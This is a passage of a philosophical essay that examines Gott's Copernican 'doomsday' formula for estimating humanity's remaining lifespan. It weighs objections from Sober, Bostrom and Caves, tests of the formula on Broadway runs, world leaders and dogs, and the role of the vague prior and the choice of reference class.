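The philosopher Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, asks why this should be decisive when we know how long many other species have lasted. He expects most biologists to tell anyone without data that "you should go out and get some". Some existing data counts against Gott. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen assembled evidence that, within a larger group, a genus or family is equally likely to die out whatever its age, whereas Gott's formula implies that older ones will probably last longer. Sober concedes that Van Valen studied genera and families, not species, but he thinks the evidence shows that nobody can assume in advance how a species' age affects its chances of survival.

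Monton and Kierland defend Gott by imagining that you visit a park full of geysers with no idea how long geysers erupt. A stopwatch beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a stopwatch beside another shows 10 years. You would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed to have arrived just in time to see the second stop. They conclude that you must have learned something from the second geyser's age. Sober could reply that, for all you know, most geysers erupt for slightly more than 10 years. Monton and Kierland admit that this agnosticism isn't irrational, but they think it would be hard to keep up in practice.

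They are right that the older geyser is the better bet. As they acknowledge, part of that judgement may come from thinking about causes, because whatever has kept a geyser going for ten years will probably keep it going for longer. The story also supports only a ranking of the two geysers, not Gott's exact odds for either.

Bostrom objects that we know far more about humanity than the visitor knows about geysers. In *The Doomsday Argument* he imagines a terrorist whose group will blow up Stonehenge that night, and who would be foolish to use the monument's age to predict how long it will last. Gott can avoid such cases by using the formula only where we have no other relevant information, but then, Bostrom says, he can't use it for human survival. Gott answered in 2007 that any personal estimate for humanity would rest on speculation alone. That is true of many estimates for nuclear war or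 engineered diseases, but astronomers base their estimates for asteroid strikes on craters and surveys of the sky.

Even if the geyser example answers Sober's and Bostrom's objections, it doesn't settle which process to time, because the stopwatch beside each geyser already fixes that choice. Suppose you knew that a jet had been spouting for 10 minutes, that the vent beneath it had been active for 10 years, and that both would stop together. You would have two ages for one ending and no reason to prefer either. Monton and Kierland leave the problems particular to humanity's future for another occasion. In a comment on space colonies quoted by Centauri Dreams, Monton times technology, which he says "hasn't been around very long", but in their paper he and Kierland time intelligent life. Gott's comparison with telescopes doesn't help either, because timing civilisation and timing the species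 each use only one age, so neither corresponds to a sharper telescope.

### The comparison with mammals

Gott uses records of other species only to check his answer. In 1997 he pointed out that his range for our total lifespan, 205,000 to 8 million years, is consistent with the lifespans of *Homo erectus* (1.6 million years), *Tyrannosaurus rex* (2.5 million) and the average mammal species (2 million). In 2007 he calculated that a random mammal species has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years, and he called the similarity to his own result "sobering".

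For this calculation he assumed that mammal species die out the way radioactive atoms decay. The chance of surviving another *z* years is then e^(−z/2,000,000), whatever the species' age. It falls to 97.5% after about 50,000 years and to 2.5% after about 7.4 million.

| | Gott's formula for *Homo sapiens* | Mammal records |
|---|---|---|
| Lower 95% limit | 5,100 years | 50,000 years |
| Even chance of ending within | 200,000 years | 1.4 million years |
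| Upper 95% limit | 7.8 million years | 7.4 million years |
| Chance of ending within 200,000 years | 50% | 10% |

The upper limits are close, but the lower limits differ tenfold, and so do the chances that humanity will end within the next few thousand years.

The two upper limits agree only because of how old our species happens to be now. Gott's formula multiplies that age by 39, while the mammal calculation multiplies two million years by about 3.7, so the results match only for a species about 190,000 years old. For a mammal species that had already lasted two million years, Gott's formula would give an upper limit of 78 million years, and the mammal calculation would still give 7.4 million. In the mammal calculation, a species' age does not affect how much longer it is expected to last, so it is odd to cite that calculation in support of a formula based only on age.

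If Gott timed the genus *Homo* instead, his lower limit would roughly match the mammal figure, but his upper limit would be about 15 times as high. Gott could object that we should compare a genus with other genera, which last longer than species. But if we choose the records to suit the process, we can't then use them to decide which process is right.

### Broadway shows and world leaders

Gott's other evidence is that his predictions have come true. On the day *Nature* published his paper, he phoned the theatres showing the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York and asked how long each show had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol*, which had been open for 7 days, ran for another 10. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By July 2003 he could score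 312 of them, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100. The formula was right for 295, or 94.6%.

Sober considers such tests weak because the ranges are so wide. He compares them to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses produce between 1 and 99 heads. A referee of his paper ran a stricter test on the 38 shows that had closed by then, dividing each run into twenty equal parts and counting where Gott's date fell. The date fell in the first half of 20 runs and the second half of 18, with no more than four in any of the twenty parts. The formula therefore passes the stricter test too, at least for New York shows.

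The success of Gott's formula on theatre runs is unsurprising. A date chosen without regard to the theatre should fall in the first half of about half the runs and the first tenth of about a tenth of them, whether shows typically last a week or a century. Caves accepts this but calls it trivial, because it is true of the whole group and does not give the odds for any one show whose age is known. *Cats*, which closed in September 2000, had run for 6,263 days when he checked in November 1999. The formula then gave it a one in five chance of running for nearly 69 more years.

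Anyone with a large group of cases can also do without the formula. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) points out that labour economists face the same task when they estimate how long unemployment lasts from people who are still out of work. They can do this with some assumptions about how often new spells of unemployment begin. One could treat Gott's list of shows in the same way, but there is no such list for humanity.

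A high success rate also can't show which age to use in the formula. On the date Gott used, John Major had been Britain's prime minister for 938 days, and his Conservative Party had been in power for 14 years. Gott counts both predictions as successes, and both periods ended with the election of May 1997. Yet the formula had given Major a 39% chance of lasting four more years and the government a 78% chance. Those figures were compatible, because the party could have replaced its leader, but the outcome doesn't show that one age was the better choice. If we could visit 100 intelligent species at random points in their histories, the formula would probably be right for about 95 of them using the age of the species. It would probably also be right for about 95 using the age of their civilisations, if we visited those at random points too, even though the two predictions for any one species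 could be far apart.

### Weddings and old dogs

Gott's exception for weddings needs some refinement. Monton and Kierland imagine a ranger in the geyser park who takes you to see the one moment in an eruption when the water turns purple. That moment is special, but you can still use the formula because you don't know whether the purple phase comes early or late. A wedding is different because you know it comes at the start of a marriage.

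This distinction helps Gott. In 1997 he invited readers of *New Scientist* to predict the future of their relationship, employer or country, on the grounds that the magazine's arrival had no special connection with the history of any of them. The magazine's arrival does have a connection with the history of our species, since scientific journals have existed for less than 0.2% of it. But if we don't know whether science comes early or late in the life of an intelligent species, it is like the purple phase, and the formula still applies.

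Gott has more difficulty explaining old dogs. In December 1999 Caves listed the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Six were more than ten years old, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gives every dog an even chance of doubling its age, so he should have expected to win $3,000 overall.

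In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), Gott declined Caves's bets on the six old dogs, saying that he didn't do bets and that Caves had chosen the six unfairly, though the formula would apply to all 24 dogs. In Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), he said the formula would also work for a dog picked at random, and that he expected about 95% of his predictions to be right once all 24 had died. The six old dogs were dead by June 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

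Gott was probably right about the full list. He reckoned that only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of living to more than 40 times their age, so the 95% formula would succeed for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He wrote in 2007 that the youngest and oldest dogs are "special by definition", but that the formula should work for your own dog because it is unlikely to be special. But if your dog is twelve, you know it is one of the old ones. You could treat it as a random dog only if you didn't know its age, and you can't make a prediction without the age.

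The same rule weakens Gott's estimate for humanity. Instead of 24 dogs we would need a group of species, and Gott would have to show that ours isn't one of the youngest or oldest. Among mammals it is one of the youngest. If mammal species last two million years on average, as he assumes, and new ones appear at a steady rate, only about 10% of those alive today are less than 200,000 years old. *Homo sapiens* is therefore more like Brandy and Koko than like a random dog. Its chance of doubling its age is 90% based on the mammal records, compared with 50% from Gott's formula.

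Gott could answer that the proper reference class is intelligent species, and that nobody knows whether 200,000 years is young or old for one. We know that a twelve-year-old dog is old only because we have seen many dogs die. This is his best reply, but it means that observing humanity at a random moment isn't enough to support the prediction, since we could also observe an old dog at a random moment. The prediction also depends on our ignorance of how long intelligent species last, and Gott has to quantify that ignorance.

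### The vague prior

He does so with a prior that the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys recommended for a positive quantity of unknown size. Write *T* for the total duration of a process. The calculation has three parts:

- Before you learn the age, the probability density of *T* is proportional to 1/T.
- If you arrive at a random moment, the density of finding any particular age up to *T* is 1/T.
- Multiplying the two gives 1/T², and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives past/T² for every *T* longer than the past duration.

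Adding up the last expression for all durations beyond past + z gives past/(past + z), which is Gott's formula. Jeffreys used the same reasoning for a traveller who sees a tram numbered 100 in an unfamiliar town. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, there is an even chance that it has at least 200 trams.

In a 1994 letter in *Nature*, P. Buch objected that the prior is improper, because the probabilities it gives to all possible durations add up to infinity. Gott replied that this does no harm, since the probabilities add up to 1 once you know the age, and Caves agrees. Buch also objected that the formula contradicts radioactive decay, in which an old atom is no more likely to survive the next hour than a new one. Gott agreed that you shouldn't use the formula if you know the decay rate, but said that it applies when the rate is unknown and has a vague prior of its own.

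Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that humanity won't last forever. Gott does argue for this, though. If intelligent life from Earth lasted forever, almost all its members would live when it was nearly as old as the universe, whereas today it is far younger than the universe. But this argument treats you as a random member of an endless series of observers, so it already depends on a choice of observer class.

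Caves objects to the calculation for a different reason. Things that last longer are more likely to be encountered, so finding a process under way should multiply the probability of each duration *T* by *T*. This cancels the 1/*T* that comes from assuming we observe the process at a random moment. Learning the process's age then only rules out shorter durations, and getting Gott's formula would require a prior of 1/*T*². Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, also argues against Gott. Monton and Kierland answer both Caves and Olum by saying that the 1/*T* prior can describe processes already known to be under way, in which case it already includes the extra factor of *T*. Gott argued much the same in 2007. The disagreement is therefore less serious than it looks, because the formula is the same either way.

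Caves and his opponents also largely agree about when to use Gott's formula. In his 2008 paper, Caves calls it your best bet when you can't identify any time scale for the process, such as a dog's normal lifespan. Monton and Kierland rely on a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the vague prior is the only one that leaves the predictions numerically the same when you replace minutes with years, or arrive on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. They add that this proof seldom applies in practice, since we usually know something about the scale, for example that nothing on Earth will outlast the Sun. They finally defend a weaker claim than Gott's formula, that in many cases, the older a process is, the longer it will probably last.

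Gott says he uses the vague prior because he doesn't know the scale of the problem, not because he thinks there isn't one. His comparison with mammals makes this hard to accept. If the lifespans of mammal species are a guide to ours, he knows a scale, two million years, and should use it. If they aren't a guide, their agreement with his upper limit is no evidence for that limit.

It is also doubtful that the prior expresses ignorance. It makes a total duration between 1 million and 10 million years exactly as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000 years, which is a definite opinion. Benétreau-Dupin (2018) argues in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* that no single set of probabilities can represent complete ignorance, and that we shouldn't be able to learn something from nothing. He would instead use a family of priors that disagree with one another. He also complains that the choice of reference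 class in such arguments seems "entirely arbitrary or ill-defined".

The vague prior can't remove that choice, because two processes that end together but start at different times can't both have it. Suppose again that people will live in settlements for as long as there are people. Civilisation is 190,000 years younger than the species, so if civilisation lasts *T* years in total, the species lasts *U* = *T* + 190,000 years. Doubling civilisation's total from 10,000 to 20,000 years lengthens the species' total by only 5%, from 200,000 to 210,000. If *T* has the vague prior, the density of *U* is proportional to 1/(*U* − 190,000), which is a different prior with a time scale of 190,000 years. Having no idea of the scale of one total therefore means having some idea of the scale of the other.

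This is why the earlier odds based on civilisation's age contradicted those based on the species' age. Caves's prior of 1/T² has the same problem. Jaynes's proof lets you change the units in which you measure a duration, but only once you have decided when the duration began, so Gott can't use it to choose a starting point.
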